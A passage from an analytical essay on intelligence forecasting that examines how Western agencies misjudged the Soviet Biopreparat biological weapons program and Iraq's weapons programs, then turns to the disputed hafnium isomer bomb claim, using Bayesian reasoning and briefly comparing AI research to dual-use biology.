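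Russia finally let Meselson's team into Sverdlovsk in June 1992. Autopsy slides showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. On a second visit, in 1993, the researchers plotted where the victims had been. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip running southeast from the facility, in line with the wind records, a pattern that contaminated meat would not be expected to produce. Meselson published the finding in 1994 and accepted that the facility was the source. The Moscow Times article *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported this as the joint conclusion of Russian and American researchers.

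American analysts had been right about the source but wrong about several details. They thought an explosion had probably caused the release, but the cause was a filter that maintenance workers had failed to replace. They blamed meat for the later deaths because they believed inhaled anthrax always kills within days, although experiments from the 1950s had shown that symptoms can take weeks to appear.

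Even the map of the victims' locations could not show whether the facility made weapons or did defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. Meselson thought the release was small enough to have come from such research. American specialists believed it was far larger, and a defector later said that the facility had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

### Defectors and the admission of 1992

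Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a huge network of laboratories. Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how Soviet officials responded. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West slightly more about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier claims that the country had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down.

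Britain and the United States then formally protested. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March 1990 and Hoffman to 14 May. Hoffman's date has strong support, because a Soviet deputy foreign minister took notes of the meeting and a member of the ruling Politburo sent Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the program the next day. In August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons."

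British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were correct, and he repeated this in public that spring. The second major defector, Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, left only in the autumn of 1992, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). By then the program's existence was no longer in doubt, but Alibek added knowledge of its scale and plans.

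### How large the program was

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Davis counts 52 sites for Biopreparat alone, but that figure includes workshops, garages and cover operations.

Most accounts, including Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, put the program's staff at about 65,000, but Davis and Smithson differ on where those people worked. Davis reaches the figure by adding at least 50,000 people at Biopreparat to about 15,000 at the Ministry of Defence. Smithson also counts 15,000 at the ministry, but only about 30,000 at Biopreparat who belonged to the weapons program, and another 10,000 or so who worked on weapons against crops and livestock. The remaining 10,000 would have to come from health institutes, the Academy of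 Sciences and other bodies for which Smithson gives no numbers. They therefore differ by about 20,000 people on Biopreparat, the best-documented part of the program, though Davis may have counted some staff whom Smithson did not consider weapons workers.

A precise count is unlikely while Russia keeps the records closed. Zilinskas notes that almost everything outsiders know comes from people who worked in Biopreparat, and that even its managers lacked clearance to learn about top-level decisions. The CIA and the US Defense Department thought one of these sources, Alibek, exaggerated how much material the program produced, although Americans who later visited a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan were astonished by its capacity. Davis believes Soviet forces could have attacked distant cities with these weapons, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the weapons could have reached the continental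 United States, apart from Alaska.

### What Western agencies believed at each date

In November 1969, two weeks before Nixon's announcement, American officials summarised what they knew in the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969). Agencies later produced a series of reports on the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The most important, from March 1980, appears in the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The fullest public account before the defections was the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986).

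| Date | American judgment | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | The Soviets had "all the necessary means" for an offensive capability, but the intelligence was much weaker than on chemical weapons | A program had existed since 1928, and its great expansion was two years away |
| October 1979 | Too little evidence to link the rumoured deaths in Sverdlovsk to illegal weapons | Anthrax had escaped from the military facility |
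| March 1980 | "High probability" of an active weapons program at the facility, with the State Department dissenting | The facility had been producing anthrax |
| October 1981 | An active program at the facility was "possible", and the Soviets very probably still had anthrax for weapons | The Soviets had stopped production there and built a replacement at Stepnogorsk |
| 1986 | The Soviets were developing and producing biological weapons under the Ministry of Defence | This was correct, but much of the work was in Biopreparat, which the public account did not name |

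From 1980, American agencies mostly believed that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. A secret Reagan-era report, now in the Reagan Library, listed expanded facilities and probable weapons production among Soviet violations since 1972. But the agencies missed the size of the program and the civilian organisation that ran much of it. Wampler and Blanton conclude that even the Reagan administration's accusations, which many scientists thought exaggerated, understated the problem.

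In 1980, the State Department's analysts agreed that the accident had involved weapons material, but dissented because they saw too little evidence that the facility was still producing any. They may have been right about the site, since the accident forced the Soviets to stop making anthrax there. The drop from "high probability" to "possible" in 1981 may also have been accurate. But readers could not tell from either judgment whether the national program was shrinking or growing, and an agency could be right about the one site it knew about and still underestimate the program.

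Smithson considers the 1969 estimates a much worse failure. The CIA thought that Soviet commanders doubted the value of biological weapons, because the effects were slow and unpredictable and could harm the Soviet population. Smithson calls this "far off the mark", since Soviet war plans later gave the weapons a major role. But Smithson also reports that Soviet military leaders had lost interest in them by the late 1960s, as their nuclear forces grew, and that Ovchinnikov then changed their minds. The CIA's judgment may therefore have been less wrong in 1969 than by 1972, and the larger mistake would have been to keep relying on it after Soviet leaders had changed course.

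Any conclusion is provisional because the declassified record is incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as saying that an unknown number of CIA reports remain secret. The 1986 booklet was written for the public, so its omission of Biopreparat does not prove that every analyst was unaware of it.

### Why they underestimated it

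Zabrocka's *Under the Microscope* (2013), a Stanford thesis based on declassified American documents, blames dual use above all. Scientists study how a disease spreads and how to protect people from it whether they want to cure the disease or use it as a weapon. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in 1986 that peaceful and military research were "virtually indistinguishable". Smithson adds that weapons laboratories have few features a satellite could recognise. Dual use is a good explanation of how Biopreparat escaped notice, because its institutes made real medicines.

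Dual use does not fully explain why analysts underestimated the program. Evidence that fits either a civilian or a military purpose should have left their estimates unchanged, so something else must have made the starting estimate low or stopped them from looking for better evidence. The facility at Sverdlovsk was also not disguised as a civilian site, and American analysts had long suspected it.

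Davis blames neglect. After 1969, Western governments transferred or retired their specialists, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets, believing that only nuclear weapons mattered. In 1979 a senior British official still described the biological threat as "nebulous". Analysts recognised the signs of the Sverdlovsk accident only after a newspaper report indicated what to look for, which supports this explanation. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge American intelligence from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value", and that from the 1980s slightly better. This improvement also supports Davis's explanation, because biological research was just as ambiguous in both decades, but officials were paying attention after Sverdlovsk.

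The evidence for mirror imaging is strongest in 1969. In a report that year, American officials noted that biological weapons act slowly and are hard to confine to a target, and predicted that Soviet leaders would be reluctant to start using them because Soviet territory was vulnerable too. The CIA reasoned similarly. Davis thinks Nixon's announcement made matters worse by suggesting that the American weapons had not worked, when they had. If Western officials believed the weapons were useless, they had little reason to expect anyone else to build them. By the 1980s, however, the US government was openly accusing the Soviet Union of cheating, so mirror imaging cannot explain why it still failed to see the full program.

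The lack of inspections prolonged the argument over the source of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which two visits by scientists resolved after thirteen years. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* contrasts the Biological Weapons Convention with the later Chemical Weapons Convention, which has mandatory inspections and an agency to enforce them.

It is harder to say whether inspectors would have found Biopreparat. Pasechnik had told the experts who visited in January 1991 where to go and what to ask, and they still came back with suspicions rather than proof. Inspectors without a defector's help would have faced dozens of institutes with plausible civilian purposes. The US government used a similar argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote its view that the protocol would not improve "our ability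 to verify BWC compliance" and would put business secrets at risk. They contrast this with the view of a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, who favoured combining declarations with routine and surprise inspections. United Nations inspectors did expose Iraq's biological program in the 1990s, but only with powers that Iraq had to accept after its defeat.

These explanations are largely compatible. Dual use made the evidence ambiguous, some of it went unread through neglect, and the belief that nobody would want such weapons kept estimates low until 1979. Without inspections, one of the few ways to correct the mistake was missing.

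### The Soviet belief in an American program

Soviet officials made the opposite error. The United States destroyed its biological weapons in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. According to Davis, Soviet leaders did not believe that any country would be foolish enough to give up such a capability, and they regarded the convention as a worthless piece of paper. This too was mirror imaging, because they were planning to cheat and assumed that the Americans were doing the same.

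American agencies had encouraged Soviet suspicions about American biological weapons. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. Leitenberg says that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and that it stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

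Researchers disagree about how much harm the deception did. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief and given the program more impetus. The Bangor Daily News, in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), reported that the book suggested the false stories may have helped fuel the Soviet program. In 2014, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention.

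Leitenberg's three reasons are that Central Committee papers never mention the American stories, that Soviet intelligence never located a site for the supposed American work, and that former officials and scientists did not describe the stories as a cause. The papers are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992, and the decision was made in 1971. The failure to find a site does not show what Soviet leaders believed before the search. The interviews are stronger evidence, although few of the people interviewed are likely to have been present when the decision was made.

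The deception ended about six months before Soviet leaders approved the expansion, so it could have influenced them. But they also had other reasons to go ahead, including Ovchinnikov's lobbying and the low cost of the weapons, and the program had existed for four decades before the deception began. The false stories seem more likely to have strengthened a case that Soviet leaders already accepted than to have created it.

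It is also unclear how many officials believed in an American program. Managers told scientists about one to justify their work, and this claim would have been useful whether or not the managers believed it. Soviet public statements are not reliable evidence of what officials believed either. CISSM's *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era* describes an almost continuous campaign of false accusations against the United States from 1949 to 1988, and people who invent evidence of a foreign program may or may not believe that a real one exists.

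Soviet intelligence looked for an American biological weapons program for about twenty years and found nothing. This should have considerably lowered its estimate of the probability that one existed, because the United States was much easier to investigate than the Soviet Union. But an analyst who is certain that the other side is cheating can take an empty search as evidence that the program is well hidden, and then no search can change the analyst's mind.

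### Disputes about present-day programs

Yeltsin promised to close the program, but outsiders have never been able to confirm that all of it closed. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American experts into its military laboratories. Negotiations over the visits had broken down by 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive program. Zilinskas argued in 2016 that parts of the Soviet program survived and could support a new one.

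In its April 2025 compliance report, the US State Department still assessed that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program, which Russia denies. In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance.

The public evidence does not settle whether Russia has such a program. Past deception and closed laboratories are reasons for suspicion, but a government may also bar outsiders from military laboratories that do only defensive work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas themselves allowed that "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared", because nobody outside knows what has happened in the laboratories since 1992.

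### What the precedent can support

People who worry about hidden capabilities have good reason to cite Biopreparat. The program employed tens of thousands of people and violated a treaty that the Soviet government had helped to write, yet for most of two decades outsiders had only fragments of evidence about it. It also shows that the number of people who know a secret is an unreliable guide to whether it will come out. No senior member defected until 1989, so an analyst in 1985 would have been wrong to assume that such a large program must already have produced a high-level defector.

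The Soviet case cannot show how often such programs escape detection. It is famous because it was extreme and came to light, while no one writes histories of the countries that complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. The same agencies that underestimated Biopreparat also raised a false alarm about yellow rain, so a forecaster who remembers only the Soviet program would overcorrect and become too suspicious.

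AI research, like biology, is dual use, so an outsider who learns that a company or government is studying a dangerous ability cannot easily tell whether the purpose is peaceful or harmful. The Soviet experience suggests asking what evidence would distinguish the two, and whether anyone is collecting it.

The comparison with AI is weaker on secrecy. Soviet scientists lived under constant surveillance, many in closed cities, with a censored press and no safe way to object or resign. Employees of an American AI company can change jobs, talk to reporters and testify to legislators. Companies also have a commercial reason to reveal what their models can do, whereas Biopreparat had to hide its most important results permanently. A military AI program in an authoritarian state would be closer to the Soviet case.

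Testers with access to an AI model can measure its abilities directly, but Western analysts in the 1970s could not enter the Soviet laboratories. If a developer keeps a model entirely to itself, its outside critics are in the same position as those analysts.

As with the nuclear estimates after 1945, analysts knew that biological weapons were possible because the United States had already built them. The history of Biopreparat therefore does not help forecasters judge whether a technology that nobody has demonstrated could work.

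## Iraq's weapons programs: first underestimated, then overestimated

American intelligence agencies badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear and biological weapons programs before the Gulf War of 1991. In 2002 they made the opposite error, concluding that Iraq was still running programs it had largely abandoned. The first error contributed to the second, because analysts who remembered underestimating Iraq were determined not to do it again.

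### What inspectors found after the Gulf War

In November 1990, while Iraqi troops occupied Kuwait, American analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated program to build one. After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out early the next year, the United Nations (UN) said it would lift economic sanctions only if Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The IAEA inspected nuclear sites, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the biological and chemical weapons.

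Inspectors and defectors soon revealed that Iraq had tried several methods of enriching uranium and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. According to the *Case Study* in the WMD Commission's 2005 report to President George W. Bush, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, Iraqi officials admitted to a large program in early summer 1991, after the IAEA confronted them with evidence of enrichment equipment. They still hid much of their work on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate out the uranium a bomb needs.

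The biological program stayed hidden for four more years. Before the war, American analysts thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In its later declarations Iraq admitted to 30,165 litres, along with 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with anthrax and other agents.

Trade evidence and an insider forced the admission. Early in 1995, UNSCOM showed Iraqi officials that in 1988 Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, than its small civilian industry could use. Like the calcium shipped to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, the medium had innocent uses, but not in such quantities. After Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, defected in August, Iraq released a large cache of documents and began to make much fuller declarations. Smithson argues that UNSCOM's success disproves the common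 belief that biological weapons inspections cannot work. The case shows what inspectors can do with broad access and trade records, although it is hard to know how much they would have achieved without Kamil's defection.

### The weapons Iraq had already destroyed

By then most of the weapons no longer existed. In July 1991, when inspections proved more intrusive than Saddam had expected, he ordered Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Only a handful of officials knew, and Iraq did not properly document the destruction. Iraq kept a biological production plant at Al-Hakam until 1996, when UNSCOM supervised its demolition.

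Iraq's denials had therefore become mostly true, but it could not prove them, and its new candour about the past persuaded inspectors that it was still hiding something. Kamil told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programs were moribund. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) notes that the public heard the opposite. He could not explain why intelligence agencies paid so little attention to what Kamil had said. In a review released in 2012 and quoted by PJ Media (2012), the CIA conceded that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995 and that analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq's behaviour had changed.

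Iraq also kept acting as if it were hiding weapons. Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted but also wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. He feared that unlimited inspections would help the United States find and kill him. Some scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid to tell him. Saddam waited until late 2002 to tell his senior officers that Iraq had no such weapons, and many of them still believed that it did.

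### The October 2002 estimate

UN inspections in Iraq ended in 1998. Two years later, American analysts still saw no major steps to rebuild the nuclear program. In September 2002, as Congress debated military action, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, the agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons programs. They produced it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months.

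The table compares the main judgments in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002) with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the American-led invasion of March 2003.

| Judgment in October 2002 | Stated confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has kept up its banned weapons and missile programs and enlarged some of them | High | Iraq had ended nuclear work in 1991 and large-scale biological work by 1996. There were no credible signs of new chemical weapons production. The missiles did exceed UN range limits |
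| Iraq possesses chemical and biological weapons | High | No biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one |
| American agencies are not detecting portions of these programs | High | No hidden production of weapons |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No attempt to restart the program, and a steady loss of expertise |

The agencies had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam would use such weapons or whether he might share them with al-Qaeda. They admitted that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of the programs, yet they were highly confident that the programs included parts they could not see.

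Analysts had little evidence for their estimate that Iraq held 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons, much of it added in the past year. They based the total largely on gaps in Iraq's accounting and on its production capacity. They inferred the recent growth from satellite photographs of trucks at ammunition depots, which they took to be moving chemical weapons. But the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts did not know how much it had grown. Much of the apparent increase in activity may have been an increase in photographs. After the war, imagery specialists concluded that the trucks had probably been doing routine work with conventional munitions.

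### Curveball

Earlier estimates had said that Iraq could have biological weapons, but the 2002 estimate said that it had them, mainly because of an Iraqi chemical engineer with the code name Curveball, who had told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. The Germans would not let American officers question him. They passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check his reliability.

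Three other sources each provided one report that seemed to confirm the story. One of them later withdrew the report. American officials had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but his report still appeared in the estimate five months later. The estimate referred to multiple sources, and its readers could not tell that nearly all the information came from one man.

Analysts trusted Curveball because his reports were detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already believed. Jervis points out the danger of circular reasoning, since analysts could then use those reports to support the same beliefs. Curveball's reports may also have fitted the known facts so well because he had looked them up on the internet. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little chemical program left,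 until Curveball's reports on biological weapons pushed them back. The chemical and biological judgments therefore could not count as independent support for each other.

In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be inventing his story. The division chief later said he passed this on to the CIA's deputy director, who did not remember hearing it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the commission also heard of a telephone call warning the director, George Tenet, against relying on Curveball. Tenet did not recall such a warning either. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile factories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. By early 2004, travel records had shown that Curveball was not in Iraq when he claimed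 to have been at a biological weapons facility, and the CIA withdrew his reports that May.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment depended on thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq began trying to buy in 2001. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuge rotors. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

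Strong evidence supported the rocket explanation. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as the ones in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They would have worked badly as centrifuge rotors. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, far more than any country with a secret program had ever run.

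All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way. But the strength of that evidence also depended on how likely Iraq would have been to buy the tubes if it had no nuclear program. Iraq already built rockets from identical tubes, so the purchase was quite likely either way. Its use of front companies to buy them was also quite likely either way, because sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes even for conventional weapons, and it used front companies for legitimate goods too.

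Some of the missing facts were easy to get. The army's rocket specialists called the tubes poor material for rockets without knowing the specifications of Iraq's own rockets. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in early September 2002, saying it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The Department of Energy nevertheless agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied on other evidence, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. Those reports turned out to be based on forged documents. The CIA said it would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The majority view therefore combined two arguments, and the supporters of each rejected the main evidence for the other.

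### Concealment as an explanation for everything

Analysts rightly concluded from their experience in 1991 that Iraq could hide a large program, so failing to see one was weak evidence that none existed. In 2002, according to the council that drafts national estimates, they worried about another surprise like that of 1991. They began to treat missing or contrary evidence as a sign of successful deception.

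The WMD Commission gives several examples of analysts treating contrary evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception or concealment. When Iraq said that its aluminum tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that Curveball's mobile factories supposedly took, and analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to fool them. In a memorandum on the mobile factories, the CIA told a senior official that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

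Under Bayes' rule, assuming that Iraq can hide its weapons perfectly may justify ignoring a search that finds nothing, but it doesn't justify treating that search as evidence of weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 80 percent sure that Iraq has mobile factories, or odds of 4 to 1. If a search has a 50 percent chance of finding factories that exist, finding nothing halves the odds to 2 to 1 and lowers the probability to 67 percent. If the analyst believes that Iraq can hide its factories from any search, the probability stays at 80 percent. The probability would rise only if inspectors were more likely to find nothing when the factories exist than when they don't, which makes no sense unless inspectors often raise false alarms.

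The inspections should also have made analysts less ready to assume that Iraq was hiding weapons programs. Analysts had underestimated those programs in 1990, when outsiders had little access to the country. From 1991 to 1998 inspectors worked inside Iraq, and after 1996 they found no conclusive evidence that its denials were false. Their failure to find such evidence deserved more weight than a failure to detect a program from abroad.

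Obstruction was better evidence, because a government with nothing to hide would normally cooperate. But analysts never tested this assumption against other motives for obstruction, such as Saddam's fear of looking weak to Iran. Even attempts to comply could look suspicious. Powell played the Security Council an intercepted order to "remove" references to nerve agents and presented it as proof of concealment. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study found that Powell and the agencies had misread the order. Jervis suggests that such orders may have been attempts to show that Iraq had abandoned its programs.

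### What could have counted against the claim

Jervis argues that the agencies should have worked out what they would expect to see if the programs existed and then reported what was missing. Enriching uranium in centrifuges requires many parts besides rotors, and nobody had evidence that Iraq was trying to buy them. Mobile anthrax factories would need safety equipment that nobody had seen. American agents had approached Iraqi scientists around the world, and even some in Iraq, without learning of active programs. The scientists might have been lying or might not have known, but the estimate should at least have discussed their answers.

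The agencies seldom asked for such evidence. Early in 2002 the CIA told its officers to look for information about Iraqi weapons, which encouraged them to report suspicions and ignore sources who had seen nothing. British intelligence had avoided this problem during the Second World War by wording its questions about a suspected German weapon so that agents could not tell what answer their superiors expected.

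The CIA's nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. Perhaps six or seven senior officials knew of Saddam's decision to stop, so such a source would have been nearly impossible to find. In twelve years the agencies wrote no analysis of whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. The official responsible for estimates on the region said it would have been very hard to publish the idea, even as an exercise in challenging the consensus.

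The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to offering an alternative view. It judged the evidence inadequate to show that Iraq had a coherent nuclear weapons effort, and it refused to predict when Iraq might get a bomb. But it did not say that Iraq had stopped pursuing nuclear weapons, and it thought Saddam was making at least a limited effort to preserve the option of building them.

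Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, which allowed an unusually direct test of the American and British agencies' estimates. They found nothing at what was supposed to be an important biological weapons site and saw the aluminium tubes being used as rocket parts, but the agencies did not revise their estimates.

### Three inquiries and a dissent

The Senate committee concluded in July 2004 that the intelligence did not support many of the estimate's judgments. It blamed "groupthink" (pressure to agree with colleagues) and "layering" (building one judgment on another and forgetting how uncertain the earlier one was). The Butler review of British intelligence, published the same month, called the lack of interest in the new inspectors' results "odd". In 2005 the Robb-Silberman commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments", the Arms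 Control Association reported. The commission accepted that suspicion of Iraq had been a reasonable starting point, but said it had hardened into a presumption, so that analysts demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons.

Jervis, a political scientist who had studied the case for the US government, accepts many of these criticisms but argues that the most reasonable conclusion from the available evidence was still that Iraq probably had active programs and a small stock of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. In Jervis's view, the evidence was enough to win a civil suit against Saddam, which requires only that a claim be more likely than not, but not to convict him in a criminal trial. The agencies' worst mistakes, Jervis argues, were being too certain and not seeing how much they were relying on Iraq's past behaviour. Jervis accuses the Senate committee in particular of assuming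 that a wrong answer must have come from bad reasoning, and doubts that it would have found the same faults if the weapons had turned up.

If an event given a 70 percent probability does not happen, that alone cannot show the forecast was unreasonable, but it is much stronger evidence against a forecaster who claimed to be nearly certain the event would happen.

Jervis also notes that the intelligence services of other countries, including some whose governments opposed the war, believed that Iraq had active programs. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because several of them could have been repeating the same mistaken information. The WMD Commission found that the services had shared reports and even analysis without revealing their sources. Still, nobody outside the agencies had proposed anything close to the truth, and the commission doubted that considering Iraq's politics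 more carefully would have changed the outcome.

The argument is least convincing on the nuclear program. The commission considered the purpose of the tubes a technical question that analysts could have answered with facts available at the time. Without the tubes, the CIA would have had no case that Iraq was rebuilding its program, and without Curveball, the agencies would probably have kept their older view that Iraq could have biological weapons. Jervis largely concedes this, writing that the failure would have been much smaller without Curveball and the CIA's lead analyst on the tubes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the estimate the agencies would then have written a different judgment or a less certain version of the same one.

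### The debate over political pressure

The Robb-Silberman commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any of the agencies' judgments, though many people believed that the agencies had told the Bush administration what it wanted to hear. The analysts the commission interviewed all denied that pressure had changed their judgments. When a Senate interviewer told Richard Kerr, a former CIA official who led an internal review, that the committee could find nobody who had felt pushed, he replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you." Analysts' denials are useful but not conclusive, because people may be unwilling to admit that they yielded or unaware that they did.

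The commission also said it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, as quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argued that, without a full account, nobody could tell whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard.

Jervis doubts that pressure caused the original error, and offers better evidence than the interviews. In the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure over Iraq, the CIA had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges, and Curveball's reports had begun under President Clinton. The agencies also kept saying, despite repeated challenges from senior officials, that there was no credible evidence of a working partnership between Saddam and al-Qaeda. If they had simply been trying to please the administration, they would probably have given way on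 that too.

Pressure better explains the failure to correct the estimate. By the winter of 2002–03, many officials thought war was certain. When a CIA officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims in Powell's speech, a superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said". The Department of Energy's analyst denied any pressure but acknowledged that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Jervis suspects that people stopped examining the evidence carefully once they saw a reassessment would be unwelcome, which would explain why the inspectors' results that winter changed so little.

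## Suspected weapons that may be physically impossible

Analysts who studied foreign nuclear and biological programs after 1945 knew that such weapons could work. Two later disputes involve suspected weapons that may be physically impossible. One was about a bomb made from a rare form of the metal hafnium. Some Pentagon officials hoped to build one and feared that Russia was doing so. The other is about whether an unknown device injured American diplomats and intelligence officers in the incidents known as Havana syndrome.

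### Possible, possessed and used

An accusation that a rival has attacked someone with an exotic weapon makes three claims: the weapon is possible, the rival has it, and the rival has used it. The second claim can't be true unless the first is, and the third can't be true unless the second is, so each can't be more probable than the one before it. If the weapon is possible but nobody has built it, only the first claim is true.

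Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives a ray weapon a 60 percent chance of being possible, a 50 percent chance that a rival has built it if it is possible, and a 10 percent chance that the rival has used it if the rival has it. The analyst then puts the chance that the rival has the weapon at 30 percent and the chance that the rival has used it at 3 percent. A colleague who thinks the weapon almost certainly violates the laws of physics would also give a very low figure for use. Both would say that an attack has probably not taken place, but they would disagree about whether to prepare for one, because only the analyst sees a substantial chance that the rival has the weapon.

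Proof that a suspected weapon is physically impossible would show that no country has it or has used it. Proof that a rival had used it would show that the weapon is possible and that the rival had it. But evidence that nobody used it on a particular occasion only slightly lowers the probability that it is possible or that someone has it.

### The 1999 hafnium claim

Some atomic nuclei, called isomers, can hold extra energy for a long time before releasing it. One isomer of hafnium has a half-life of 31 years and releases its energy as gamma rays. Science & Technology Review (2005), the magazine of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, reported estimates that one gram could release more energy than 200 kilograms of TNT. Pentagon budget documents gave a much lower figure, equivalent to 10 kilograms of TNT per gram, but the known energy of each nucleus supports Livermore's figure.

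A weapon that uses stored energy needs a way to release it on demand. In January 1999 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, and several colleagues reported that X-rays could do this with a nuclear isomer of hafnium. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004), the group aimed a dental X-ray machine at less than a microgram of the isomer and counted a few percent more gamma rays at two of the energies it emits naturally. The excess was less than three standard deviations above the background, which is weak evidence for a surprising effect.

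The physicist Peter Zimmerman, who was about to become chief scientific adviser to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, could see no effect in the published data. He recalls in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb* that the X-rays seemed to suppress almost as many of the gamma-ray signals as they enhanced, which is the pattern random noise would produce.

### Why it conflicted with known physics

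The hafnium isomer lasts for decades because its nucleus has a lot of spin in an orientation that it cannot easily change. To release the energy early, an X-ray would have to lift the nucleus into a slightly higher state from which it could decay more easily. Nobody had observed such a state in hafnium, but Collins's group proposed one to explain its result.

Even when a suitable state exists, nuclei absorb X-rays very rarely. Within weeks, physicists sent three comments to the journal that had published the claim, pointing out that the hafnium would have to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than nuclear theory predicted. Other physicists put the gap at a factor of ten million.

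This mismatch could not refute the claim by itself, because the theory might have been incomplete or the critics might have misapplied it. The critics allowed a small chance that the electrons around the nucleus were absorbing the X-rays and passing their energy to it. Collins later adopted a similar explanation, but Evgenii Tkalya, a theorist at Moscow State University, calculated that the process was far too weak.

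A large conflict with established theory justifies a low starting probability. If a physicist gives the claim a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the Dallas result is 50 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the result raises the probability to only about 1 in 200.

### The JASON review

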